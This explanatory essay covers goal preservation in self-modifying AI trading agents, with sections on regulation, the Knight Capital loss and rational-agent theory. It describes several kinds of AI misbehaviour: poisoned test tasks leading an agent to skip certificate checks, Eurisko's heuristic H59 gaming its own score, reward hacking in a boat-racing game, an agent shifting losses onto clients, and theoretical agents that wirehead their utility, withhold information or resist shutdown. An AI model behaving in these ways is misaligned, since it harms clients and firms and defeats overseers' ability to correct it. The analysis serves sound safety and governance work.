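# Goal preservation in self-modifying AI agents used by firms

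## How deployed agents modify themselves, and what their goals are

An AI agent is a program that works on a task over many steps and takes actions such as looking up prices, running code, writing files and placing orders. Most agents in 2026 consist of a large language model (a neural network that produces text) and a harness (the prompts, tools, memory and code around the model). Firms have begun to use such agents for trading, advice and software work, and some of these agents can rewrite parts of themselves. Self-modification is a lasting change that an agent makes to its own instructions, memory, tools, code or weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training). The resulting version is the agent's successor.

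A firm may state its objective once, while its agent changes many times. Goal preservation means that the agent aims at the same thing after a modification as before it. Researchers disagree about how a firm could be sure of this. Some want a mathematical proof before each change, some a statistical test, and some rules that the agent cannot modify. Others would prefer an agent that lets people correct its goal later. Competition between firms also affects which changes survive.

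### What an agent can change

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, divides the changeable parts of an agent into model weights, memory, tools and skills, and workflow. Memory is the easiest to alter. An agent writes down that a client dislikes tobacco shares, or that a trade went badly, and retrieves the note weeks later. Editing a prompt has a wider effect because the prompt governs every task. A skill is a stored procedure, such as one for checking an earnings report, that the agent loads when needed. Harness code controls which tools the model may call, in what order and with which checks. Changing the weights requires further training, and the result is hard to inspect because the altered numbers do not show what the model will now do.

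A modification can cause trouble even if it contains nothing harmful. Chen and colleagues argue that legitimate information becomes unsafe when an agent reuses it more widely, or gives it more authority, than the original situation justified. For example, an agent could turn a remark about one client into a rule for all clients.

An agent may also be able to edit the updater, the part of the system that proposes, tests and installs modifications, because it also consists of prompts and code. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such research system, Hyperagents, in which one agent rewrites both its own procedure for making improvements and a second agent that does the tasks. Roesner and Kohno (2026) tampered with the system's test problems by including tasks that used self-signed security certificates. The rewriting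 agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean problems.

### One cycle of self-modification

The example from here on is a trading agent whose firm has told it to maximise profit minus twice a risk measure, and lets it edit its own instructions each quarter. Pu and colleagues break such an edit into four stages: diagnosis, proposal, evaluation and implementation. In diagnosis, the agent reads its trading log and finds that it held falling shares too long. It then proposes adding an instruction to sell any share that drops 8% below its purchase price. In evaluation, it backtests the old and new instructions by running both on past prices, and compares the scores. If the new version passes this check, called the acceptance test, the agent saves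 it and starts trading under it the next morning.

The same four stages can operate on the updater, and Pu and colleagues show the difference with three variants of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested work:

- One variant adds an instruction to its own prompt to run tests before submitting. Its later work changes, but its way of improving does not.
- Another variant leaves that prompt alone and revises the rule that selects examples for its training, so that more of them show a missed test put right. This affects how later versions learn.
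- The recursive variant revises the procedure that produces such selection rules. The old procedure adjusted a rule directly from failure counts. The new one searches over several candidate rules, and the agent judges it by running trial cycles of improvement.

In their notation, h is the agent's working policy, B is the set of choices that govern how h is revised, and U is the procedure that revises B. Each cycle uses B and new experience to produce the next h, then uses U and feedback to produce the next B and U. Because U helps to produce its own replacement, a flaw in it can affect every later cycle. The example assumes that the acceptance criteria in all three variants come from outside and stay fixed, which a firm would have to enforce.

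Within the cycle, Chen and colleagues distinguish two separate kinds of evidence that an updater uses to select among candidate changes, a score for usefulness and a condition for authorisation. The stop-loss rule above may have raised the backtest score in every year on record, but the firm may still not permit an agent to sell a client's holdings automatically. Meeting the authorisation condition shows only that a candidate satisfies the controls that someone thought to include.

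### Three meanings of "goal"

Whether a modification preserves the agent's goal depends on what the word refers to, and writers use it for at least three things.

One form of goal is a utility function, a rule written into the agent's code that gives each outcome a number. The agent picks the option with the highest expected number. In the example, the rule would be P − 2R, where P is expected profit and R, the risk measure, is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases (called conditional value-at-risk in finance). Suppose strategy A offers a profit of $10 million with R at $3 million, and strategy B offers $14 million with R at $6 million. A scores 10 − 6 = 4 and B scores 14 − 12 = 2, so the agent picks A. If an edit removed the factor of two, A would score 7 and B would score 8, and the agent would switch to the riskier strategy. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber,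 also has an explicit utility function, and it rewrites its software only after proving that the rewrite is useful under its current one.

"Goal" can also mean an objective stated in the agent's instructions. A prompt might include the sentence "maximise profit minus twice the risk measure", but no code has to compute that formula. The language model bases its decision on the whole prompt, so an edit elsewhere, such as a new paragraph praising bold positions, could change how the model weighs risk while the wording of the objective stays the same.

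The remaining sense of "the agent's goal", and the one used here, is what the agent's decisions in fact aim at, which an observer can infer from its behaviour. Suppose option A has a profit of $10 million and a risk of $3 million, option B has a profit of $14 million and a risk of $6 million, and the agent's log records that it chose B. If it trades profit against risk at a fixed rate k, then 14 − 6k must exceed 10 − 3k, so k must be below 4/3, less than the 2 in its instructions. But this inference holds only if the agent estimated the risks correctly. If it had put B's risk at $4.5 million, it would have scored B at 14 − 9 = 5 and A at 10 − 6 = 4, and chosen B while following its instructions. A record of choices therefore limits which combinations of goals and beliefs the agent could have had, but identifying its goal also takes evidence about what it expected.

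Language-model agents usually have a stated objective and an aim that observers can infer, but no explicit utility function. This makes goal preservation harder to define for them than for the agents in most of the theory, and a theorem about utility functions applies to them only to the extent that some utility function describes their behaviour well.

### Objective, proxy and an early failure

The firm's intended objective is what the firm wants the agent to achieve, including the limits the agent must respect. It is nearly always broader than the sentence in the prompt. The firm in the example also wants its agent to obey market rules and to avoid ruining a client relationship for a small gain, whether or not anyone wrote that down.

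The updater also cannot measure the intended objective directly. It relies on a measurable proxy, which in trading is typically a backtest score. *Agentic Trading*, a survey of 185 studies by Xia, You and colleagues (2026), warns that trading agents can exploit flaws in the simulator that produces the score. For instance, a backtest might assume that an order of any size goes through at the closing price. An agent that tests its edits against this simulator will tend to keep edits that favour huge orders in thinly traded shares, even though those orders would push the price against it in a real market. The problem also occurs outside finance. Pu and colleagues cite work by Song and colleagues (2026) in which the scores used to accept changes rose while externally measured correctness fell.

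An early, clear case is Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built at Stanford in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Eurisko used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to find new ideas, and it could write new heuristics and revise old ones. Each heuristic had a worth score of up to about 1,000. Lenat reports in his 1983 paper, *EURISKO*, that a heuristic labelled H59 quickly rose to 999. Close monitoring showed that H59 listed itself as one of the discoverers whenever the program made a conjecture of high worth. The score was meant to measure usefulness, but H59 raised its score without being useful. Safeguards were hard to add because the heuristics had full access to the program's code, including any safeguards. Lenat settled on a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify, an early example of a fixed core. Another heuristic was to remove all machine-made heuristics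 because they were terrible. One of the first heuristics that Eurisko removed under this rule happened to be the rule itself.

Eurisko designed the fleets that won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, but its success also depended on Lenat, who went through its output each morning and deleted heuristics that looked invalid or undesirable. He attributed the win about 60% to human work and 40% to the program. When Eurisko modified its own control code, it always introduced a bug.

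### What trading agents do in 2026

Language models make useful edits to text and code far more often than Eurisko did, and researchers have applied them to trading. *EvolveTrade* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype that allocates a simulated portfolio among 15 large American companies and cash. After every five trading days, the same language model, in a separate call, reads the agent's decisions, reasons and returns, and rewrites the trading prompt. The weights and tools stay fixed. Of the four stages, this call covers both diagnosis and proposal, and the new prompt goes into use without an acceptance test.

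The financial results were mixed. Kim and colleagues ran the system in six one-month periods, three with each of two language models, and compared it with other language-model traders. It had the best return, and the best return relative to volatility, in three of the six periods. In January 2025 it gained 5.1%, while an agent with the same tools and a fixed prompt gained 3.3%. In April 2026, a rising market, it gained 3.7%, while a simpler agent with a fixed prompt gained 11.6%. More frequent rewriting did not help, and daily updates gave the lowest average return of the four intervals tried, perhaps because the updater was reacting to noise.

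The initial prompt describes the job of a portfolio manager who analyses data and produces an allocation, but it states no aim such as profit or safety. The updater's instructions include the sentence "There is no predefined objective or category to optimize." Yet a later prompt from one run describes a manager "focused on maximizing risk-adjusted returns while preserving capital", and a prompt from another run lists "non-negotiable" rules, including a 15% ceiling on any single share. The updater wrote both the aim and the ceiling. They are sensible, but the next rewrite could delete them, because the only text the updater cannot change is a short block with the list of assets, limits on the use of data, and a few rules about answer format, cash and turnover. A firm that ran such a system would have no original statement of purpose to compare the successor with.

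In April 2026 the self-rewriting agent held on average 40% of its portfolio in cash, against 4% for the simpler agent. An observer might infer from this that the self-rewriting agent's aim had shifted towards avoiding losses. But the agent may equally have misread the market, and the allocations alone are not enough to tell which.

*Vibe-Trading* (Wu, Li and Huang, 2026) describes an open framework in which agents write and revise trading strategies. One fixed engine computes costs and results for every strategy, so a strategy cannot come with its own, more generous simulator. Each revised strategy keeps a record of its parent and starts out unvalidated. Agents can trade only under a mandate from the user, which limits order size, borrowing and the like, and a good backtest never extends that mandate. Wu and colleagues tested whether these controls hold in 250 boundary cases and whether an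 agent could complete small research tasks on synthetic data, but not whether the agents make money or keep their aims over many revisions.

Neither system shows that self-modifying trading agents are in ordinary commercial use. Xia and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to September 2026, write that self-evolution mechanisms "remain experimental" in trading, and call the results of the newer systems, including EvolveTrade, "prototype-level". There is less evidence from live trading than from simulation, though one live study, Steward, is relevant to the view that agents should not be able to change their own objectives and limits. Firms have little reason to publish a trading system that works, so the literature may understate what they run privately.

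## Why a firm would want assurance about a modified agent

Firms routinely test trading software before using it. If the software is an agent that edits itself, its next edit may replace the version the firm tested, but the firm is still responsible for what the new version does. The new version could also lose a lot of money before anyone understands why. Trading software caused a loss like this at Knight Capital, an American broker, in August 2012.

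### Losses can arrive faster than people can react

Knight's staff made every change to its software, so the case is evidence about the losses an unchecked change can cause, but little evidence about how self-modifying agents behave. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the details in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

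Knight ran a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. The program still contained code for a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg depended on a counter that added up the shares already traded and stopped the small orders once the customer's order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would have kept sending small orders even once the customer's order was full, if anyone had run it.

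In July 2012 Knight's staff wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, but it reused the flag (an on/off setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. On 27 July staff began installing the code in stages on eight servers. A technician missed one, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the work. On 1 August the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the server the technician had missed, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders.

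In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million, about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted, and later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

People had some chances to prevent this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the open, senior staff saw large positions building up, but their monitoring tool did not display the applicable limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made Power Peg run on those as well.

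That last step matters for self-modifying agents because the obvious response to a bad modification is to restore the previous version. At Knight the previous version was the dangerous one, because incoming orders now carried a flag whose meaning had changed. A firm could make a similar mistake with an agent by restoring last quarter's prompt but keeping this quarter's memory and tools, a combination nobody had tested.

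### An approval covers only the version that someone tested

The fault in Power Peg stayed hidden for seven years because the change that caused it seemed unrelated to a feature nobody used. Edits to an agent can interact in the same way. Suppose the trading agent keeps its earlier rule to sell at an 8% loss, and a later edit adds a rule to buy shares that have recently fallen by 8%. Each rule is defensible, but together they could make the agent repeatedly sell a share and buy it back, paying trading costs every time.

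The firm's original approval would not help, because the agent it approved had neither rule. A backtest of the combined version would reveal the problem only if the simulation included a cost for each trade. Xia and colleagues found that only 47 of the 80 trading systems in their core sample reported explicit transaction costs.

### The firm answers for what the agent does

Knight did not intend to send the orders, but the SEC still held it responsible for them. Many were short sales (sales of shares that the seller does not own). Knight had not marked them as short or arranged to borrow the shares, so it broke two rules besides the one on trading controls. The SEC called the violations wilful, which in securities law requires only that "the person charged with the duty knows what he is doing". A firm would probably find it hard to defend itself by arguing that its agent had adopted a forbidden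 practice by itself.

Buying the agent from a supplier also does little to reduce the firm's responsibility. According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a law firm's summary of guidance from the EU's markets regulator, a firm that uses someone else's trading algorithm "remains fully and solely responsible" for compliance with EU trading rules. If the supplier's trading agent rewrites itself overnight, the firm is responsible for a version that neither company has examined.

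Insurance may not cover the cost. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT in which US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025 and standard policies left significant gaps in cover. The growth rate looks more dramatic than it is because few firms used generative AI in 2021, so there were few grounds to sue. The gaps in cover matter more to a firm deciding what to let its agent change.

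### The firm cannot write down everything it wants

Economists have long studied a similar problem with people. A principal (such as an employer) delegates work to an agent (such as an employee), whose choices may not serve the principal's interests. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply this work to AI. The ideal solution would be a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that specifies the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Such contracts are routinely impossible because the parties cannot foresee every situation, drafting terms for all of them costs too much, and a court may not be able to verify some of what matters. Even a simple contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday omits what the parties would want if a hurricane destroyed the crop.

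Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions, which score each action an AI system takes, are incomplete for much the same reasons. In their example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game. The system spun in circles hitting targets that earned points and never finished the race. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, where a complete contract would need a reward for every possible pair of input and output.

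A modification to the trading agent can satisfy its written objective but defeat the firm's purpose. The written objective is W = P − 2R, where P is profit and R is the risk measure. The firm also cares about harms that the formula leaves out, such as lost clients. If those harms cost C, the firm's intended objective is V = P − 2R − C. Suppose P starts at $10 million, R at $3 million and C at zero, so W and V are both $4 million. The agent then adopts a rule that moves some of the firm's losing positions into clients' accounts. Profit rises to $12 million and R does not change, so W rises to $6 million. If the firm later loses clients worth $5 million, V falls to $1 million. An acceptance test based on W passes any modification that raises W, but the firm benefits only if W rises by more than C does.

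A human employee would usually know not to do this, even if the contract did not mention it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield emphasise that law and culture fill the gaps in human contracts with implied terms, and they propose research on AI that could fill gaps in the same way. Language models can already do some of this because they have learned much about what people expect. But an edit elsewhere in the prompt could change how the model fills the gaps, so self-modification is a concern even when the stated objective stays fixed.

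An employee has interests of their own, while software has only the goal its designers gave it, which could weaken the analogy. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that the relationship is cooperative in principle, but argue that a conflict arises as soon as the stated reward differs from what people want, because the system can then do better by its own measure at their expense. They also describe a more advanced system that predicts people will rewrite its reward and withholds information to keep the old one.

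Sometimes a principal leaves a contract incomplete on purpose and plans to renegotiate once it knows more. A firm might reasonably do this with an agent, starting with a rough objective and refining it every few months. But if the agent can edit its own instructions, it may fill the gaps before the firm does, as EvolveTrade's updater did when it wrote an aim into the trading prompt.

### A higher score may hide a changed aim

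A changed aim will not always hurt performance, so a firm may not notice it from the results. Suppose the agent adds a paragraph praising bold positions, and its successor takes bigger bets. The backtest covers five calm years. The old version earns $10 million with R at $3 million, for a score of 4. The new one earns $14 million with R at $4 million, for a score of 6, so it passes. Had the test period included a crash, R might have been $4 million for the old version and $8 million for the new one, giving scores of 2 and −2.

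The successor in this example gives risk less weight than before, which is a change of aim. An edit that only improved how the agent reads earnings reports could also have raised the score from 4 to 6, so the firm cannot tell from the score whether the edit it accepted changed the agent's aim.

Common weaknesses in backtests make a misleading score more likely. Of the 80 systems in Xia and colleagues' core sample, 50 were reported as tested on data from a later period than the data used to develop them. Only 48 had a reported control for survivorship bias. This bias arises when a test leaves out companies that failed, and it makes risky bets look safer than they were.

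### What rules demand when a system changes

The EU's technical standard for algorithmic trading, RTS 6, requires someone designated by senior management to review any material change to trading software before it goes live, in a depth proportionate to the change. When the firm changes what its systems do, it must also inform the traders in charge of the algorithm and the compliance and risk functions.

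On 26 February, the EU's markets regulator published a briefing on how national authorities should supervise algorithmic trading (ESMA, 2026). According to CMS's summary, a material change includes any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance, and the firm must test, approve, timestamp and record it. Most edits to a trading agent's prompt would seem to qualify. EvolveTrade rewrites its prompt every five trading days, so a European firm that used it would have to approve about 50 new versions of each agent a year. A firm whose rivals were less careful might feel pressure to skip some of those reviews.

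Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* reports that ESMA's briefing defines a strategy as decision logic that "autonomously pursues a defined trading objective". A modification that changed the agent's objective could therefore create a new strategy, which the firm would have to test before using. But the briefing is not binding, as Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing* notes, and RTS 6 itself does not mention AI. ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in their annual self-assessments.

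American bank guidance has moved away from covering self-modifying agents. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April 2026, replaced SR 11-7, which had been the main document since 2011. The new guidance recommends starting with a clear statement of a model's purpose and generally validating the model before its first use. How often to validate it after that depends partly on how often and how extensively it changes. This would suit a self-modifying agent quite well, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is also not enforceable, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a joint issuer that supervises national banks, said at the time that the agencies planned a request for information on generative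 and agentic AI.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order, the OCC (2026) calls AI "super intelligence", but the term does not imply superhuman ability. The framework ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure, so a simple agent that can initiate payments may need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), before deploying an agent and again after a material change, a bank may record what the agent is and is not designed to do. The framework does not oblige banks to do this, because it creates no enforceable requirements.

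State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for AI examinations (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State attorneys general want Congress to go further than the federal agencies have (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

Brokers have a firmer duty, because the market access rule that Knight broke requires them to maintain controls on orders and review those controls regularly. The chief executive must also certify compliance every year, and an agent that changed weekly could go through about 50 versions between certifications.

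Two regimes outside trading deal more explicitly with systems that keep changing. The EU AI Act of 2024 requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance do not count. The high-risk list includes software that judges people's creditworthiness or prices their life and health insurance, but not trading software. Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those for the listed uses to December 2027 at the latest.

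The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves some future changes to medical software in advance. Congress gave it this power in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, testing and installing them, including the results that each must achieve
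- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the risks will be controlled

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new submission. Other significant changes need a new review.

A firm could adopt the same idea voluntarily. It might let its trading agent change how it ranks shares, or vary its holding period between one and thirty days, provided each successor passed a fixed set of tests. A person would review any edit to the risk weight or to the treatment of clients. This would greatly reduce the number of reviews, but it works best for changes with clear boundaries. Software can easily check a holding period, but a new paragraph of advice in a prompt could affect almost any decision, so the firm would struggle to say in advance whether it fell within the plan. Medical software also often has a correct answer to test against,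 such as whether a scan shows a tumour, whereas a trading agent has none for most of what its firm wants.

### What practitioners say

Many people in finance doubt that agents are ready to trade alone. St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, an article for the trade publication Risk.net, that traders expect to stay in work for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have a stake in that forecast, but others without the same stake also worry about control. Mannix (2026) argues in *Why AI agents are like staff you can’t trust* that risk managers should take a more adversarial approach because of the uncertainty in generative AI. Wong (2026) writes in *Who’s counting the agent army?* that agents are growing faster than the controls to manage them.

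The scale of adoption is unclear. Banks' claims deserve "a pinch of salt", according to *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026), because adoption has no clear definition and there is no good way to measure the returns. Banking regulators are nevertheless stepping up efforts to contain the risks, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

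The usual proposal is human supervision. Speakers at a Bloomberg event stressed keeping a human in the loop, though Bowie (2026), in *AI assistants for human overseers?*, asks how long that will last. In his Institutional Investor column *Agents on the Org Chart*, Angelo Calvello advises pension funds and other asset owners to ask what a manager's agents can do, who watches them and whether the kill switch works. If an agent edits itself, asset owners would also need to ask whether the earlier answers still apply.

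### Would loss limits and a stop button be enough?

A sceptic could reply that firms do not need to know what an agent aims at, because they can cap its positions, halt it when losses reach a set level, and give someone an off switch. Harker (2026) similarly argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools to keep these systems safe.

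The Knight case strongly supports this argument. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions were piling up, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The positions eventually totalled about $6.65 billion. If they had grown steadily, they would have passed $2 million within the first second. An automatic halt could have prevented almost the entire loss without anyone needing to understand Power Peg. One lesson in WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* is that brokers should have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. For sudden, large trading losses, such controls are probably more useful than any analysis of the agent's goal, as long as the agent cannot edit them.

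Loss limits work much less well against slow losses. Suppose a changed aim costs the firm an average of $100,000 per trading day, and the agent halts if it loses $5 million in a day. The firm could lose $25 million over a year of 250 trading days without triggering the halt. A much tighter limit would not solve this, because it would also halt a sound strategy on its bad days. If daily profit has a standard deviation of $1 million and days are independent, the average over n days has a standard error of $1 million divided by √n. The $100,000 shortfall reaches two standard errors only after 400 days, or about 19 months of trading. An agent that edited itself every quarter would have made about six more modifications by then.

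A stop button has a related weakness, because someone has to know when to press it. Knight's staff could see that something was wrong and still took 45 minutes to stop the orders. Stopping also left the firm holding billions of dollars of shares it did not want.

Loss limits also never trigger when the agent's misbehaviour is profitable. An advisory agent's changes to itself might lead it to recommend funds with higher fees. The firm's income would rise, no trading limit would apply, and the first sign of trouble could be a complaint from a client or a regulator.

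## The view that a rational agent keeps its own goals

Loss limits do not catch a goal change that makes money, so a firm would be safer with an agent that never made such a change. According to one long-standing view, a sufficiently rational agent would avoid it without outside control, because it would judge any new goal by its current one and find the new goal worse. If that is right, a firm has to get the goal right once and can then let the agent rewrite everything else.

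### Omohundro's argument

The best-known version is *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro wrote for a conference on artificial general intelligence in March 2008. He uses "drive" for a tendency that an advanced AI system will have unless something explicitly counteracts it. One of his drives is to protect the system's own utility function. The transcript of his conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), gives the argument in brief:

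1. An agent chooses the actions that it expects to serve its goal best.
2. Rewriting its own software is one such action, and it affects every later decision. A faster algorithm would help the agent for the rest of its existence, and a subtle change of goal would do harm for just as long.
3. The agent therefore predicts what a successor with a different goal would do.
4. It judges this prediction by its present goal, the only one it has when it chooses.
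5. A successor that aims at something else will usually achieve less of the present goal, so the agent rejects the change.

Keeping a goal is a means of achieving it, so the argument applies to almost any goal and does not require the agent to be attached to it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot that values winning chess games. The robot would resist an attempt to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

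Omohundro also expects such agents to write their goals down explicitly. An agent can foresee that its successors will modify themselves, and their changes can serve its present goal only if that goal is clear. He thinks forbidding self-modification is hopeless, because a capable system would treat any barrier as a problem to solve.

He allows some exceptions. In the talk he lists three, all of which arise because an agent has to store its utility function somewhere:

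- The goal might refer to the stored function itself. An agent that values the time during which its stored function equals zero should set it to zero. Omohundro calls this case very obscure.
- The function might take up a lot of storage, so that the agent gains by deleting parts it expects never to use.
- The agent might gain by visibly committing itself to retaliate against rivals.

Omohundro considers the storage case unlikely, but something similar could plausibly happen with language-model agents, which can read only a limited amount of text at once. After five calm years, a trading agent that shortened its prompt might drop a sentence about market crashes.

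His 2013 essay adds cases where refusing a new goal would be even worse than accepting it. A system that has run out of money might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system would rather keep part of its goal than be destroyed. As in the main argument, the agent judges a new goal by its present one. If a firm were about to shut down its trading agent, the agent would expect to score zero on its present goal, so it would accept any new goal whose results scored above zero on the present one.

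### Hibbard's proposition

Omohundro made his argument in words. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved a version of it for a precisely defined agent. At each step, the agent looks at its history, the record of its past actions and observations. It then chooses an action together with the policy it will use at the next step. A policy is a complete rule that gives a choice for every possible history. The value of a policy π after history h is

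v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′)

Here u(h) is the utility of the history so far, and a′ and π′ are the action and the next policy that π selects. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. The agent values the future after an action by averaging over the observations that might follow, using its own probabilities. Since u is the same at every step, the agent judges all its possible successors by its present utility function.

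Hibbard argues that an agent that always picks the most valuable pair of action and next policy will never replace its policy, and therefore will not modify its utility function. He assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict gain.

The proof is by contradiction. If the agent switched to a new policy, that policy would have to be worth strictly more than the present one after at least one possible observation. But the present policy already selects the best available pair after every observation, so no policy can be worth more.

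The condition about strict gains means that the agent keeps its current policy when another scores equally well. Without it, the agent could switch to any such policy. Hibbard defends the condition by arguing that an agent has no reason to make the effort of modifying itself for no improvement. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has the same requirement.

Under the proposition, an agent can still improve its forecasts. Hibbard points out that an agent cannot use its old forecasting model to look ahead and judge whether a new one is more accurate. It has to compare both with past events, which his framework treats as ordinary learning. So some self-modification in a firm, such as adding notes to memory, may not count as a change of policy in this mathematics. For example, an agent that records client preferences and uses them by a fixed rule follows one policy throughout.

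### Three ways of valuing the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, asked which agents the argument holds for. In their model, each choice again has two parts. One part acts on the world, for example by placing an order, and the other determines what the agent will be at the next step. In policy modification, the agent selects a new policy and keeps its utility function. In utility modification, it selects a new utility function, and its successor does whatever best serves that function.

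The model lets the agent modify itself in any way at any time. This exaggerates what real agents can do, but it means a reassuring result also covers agents with fewer powers. Utility depends only on what happens in the world, so the agent gets no reward or penalty for modification itself. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the original utility function, however the agent has since changed.

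Three types of agent differ in how they value the future. A hedonistic agent judges each future by the goal it will have at that time. An ignorant agent judges the future by its present goal but does not foresee that a modification will change its later choices. A realistic agent foresees the change and judges the result by its present goal.

Suppose the trading agent can either keep its goal of profit minus twice the risk or replace it with profit alone. If it keeps the goal, it will earn $10 million next quarter at a risk of $2 million. If it changes the goal, its successor will earn $14 million at a risk of $6 million. In millions, the three agents compare the options as follows:

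| Agent | Score if it changes the goal | Score if it keeps the goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 14 | 10 − 2×2 = 6 | Changes |
| Ignorant | 10 − 2×2 = 6 | 10 − 2×2 = 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 14 − 2×6 = 2 | 10 − 2×2 = 6 | Refuses |

The hedonistic agent would change its goal even if it failed to predict its successor's behaviour. It would still expect a profit of 10, which scores 10 under the new goal and 6 under the old one.

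Utility in the model lies between 0 and 1 at each step, so the most an agent can collect over all time is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). According to the theorem for hedonistic agents, such an agent reaches this maximum by adopting a utility function that gives every outcome a 1. The trading agent would therefore go beyond a goal of profit alone and prefer one that any trade satisfies. It would then have no reason to trade well. In the worst case, Everitt and colleagues suggest, the agent would care only about surviving to collect its scores and could be hard to stop. It might instead be indifferent to being shut down.

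For ignorant agents, the theorem is that self-modification does not change the value they calculate, so an optimal ignorant agent may or may not modify itself. In the example, the agent expects a value of 6 either way, but if it changes its goal, the result will be worth 2 by its old goal. Hibbard's condition would prevent this change because it requires a strict gain, and the two expected values are tied. Everitt and colleagues note that his proposition also holds for ignorant agents. It shows that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself, but other optimal policies might.

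Under the theorem for realistic agents, if the initial policy is optimal by the realistic measure, every later policy the agent adopts will also choose optimally by the original utility function. The proof is that an agent choosing optimally would not choose a successor that acted badly after some possible observation, because this would lower the expected value of the choice. Its successor therefore also chooses optimally, and the same reasoning applies to the next step. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as adopting faster code that makes the same decisions. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a successor might still be programmed to act badly in situations that never arise.

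A firm's updater can resemble any of these agents. If its acceptance test runs the old and new versions of the trading agent on past prices and scores both with the firm's original formula, the updater is close to the realistic agent, although a backtest is a poor substitute for perfect foresight. If an edit can also change the scoring code, and the test scores the new version with the new code, the updater resembles the hedonistic agent. EvolveTrade is most like the ignorant agent because it has no acceptance test, so nothing in the system predicts what a new prompt will do before it goes into use. A firm can apply the model by scoring both versions by the old version's standard.

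That rule does not stop an agent from corrupting the evidence that goes into the score. Everitt and colleagues say that their chess agent would keep its utility function but might still alter the chess program so that it reported wins. Eurisko's heuristic H59 did something similar when it listed itself as a discoverer. Omohundro proposes defining the goal by what should happen in the world. A trading agent whose goal was to maximise the number in a profit file could simply edit the file, but this would not help an agent whose goal was to earn money.

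### Agents that make small mistakes

The theorem for realistic agents assumes that the agent never chooses badly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, dropped that assumption. They considered four imperfections, each with a limit on its size:

- The agent makes choices that are slightly worse than the best one.
- Its utility function differs slightly from the correct one.
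- It has slightly wrong beliefs about the world.
- It discounts the future too heavily.

Only imperfect choice lets misalignment grow over time. An agent with one of the other flaws still chooses perfectly by its own standards, so it never adopts a successor that it considers worse. Its original error does damage, but self-modification does not increase that damage.

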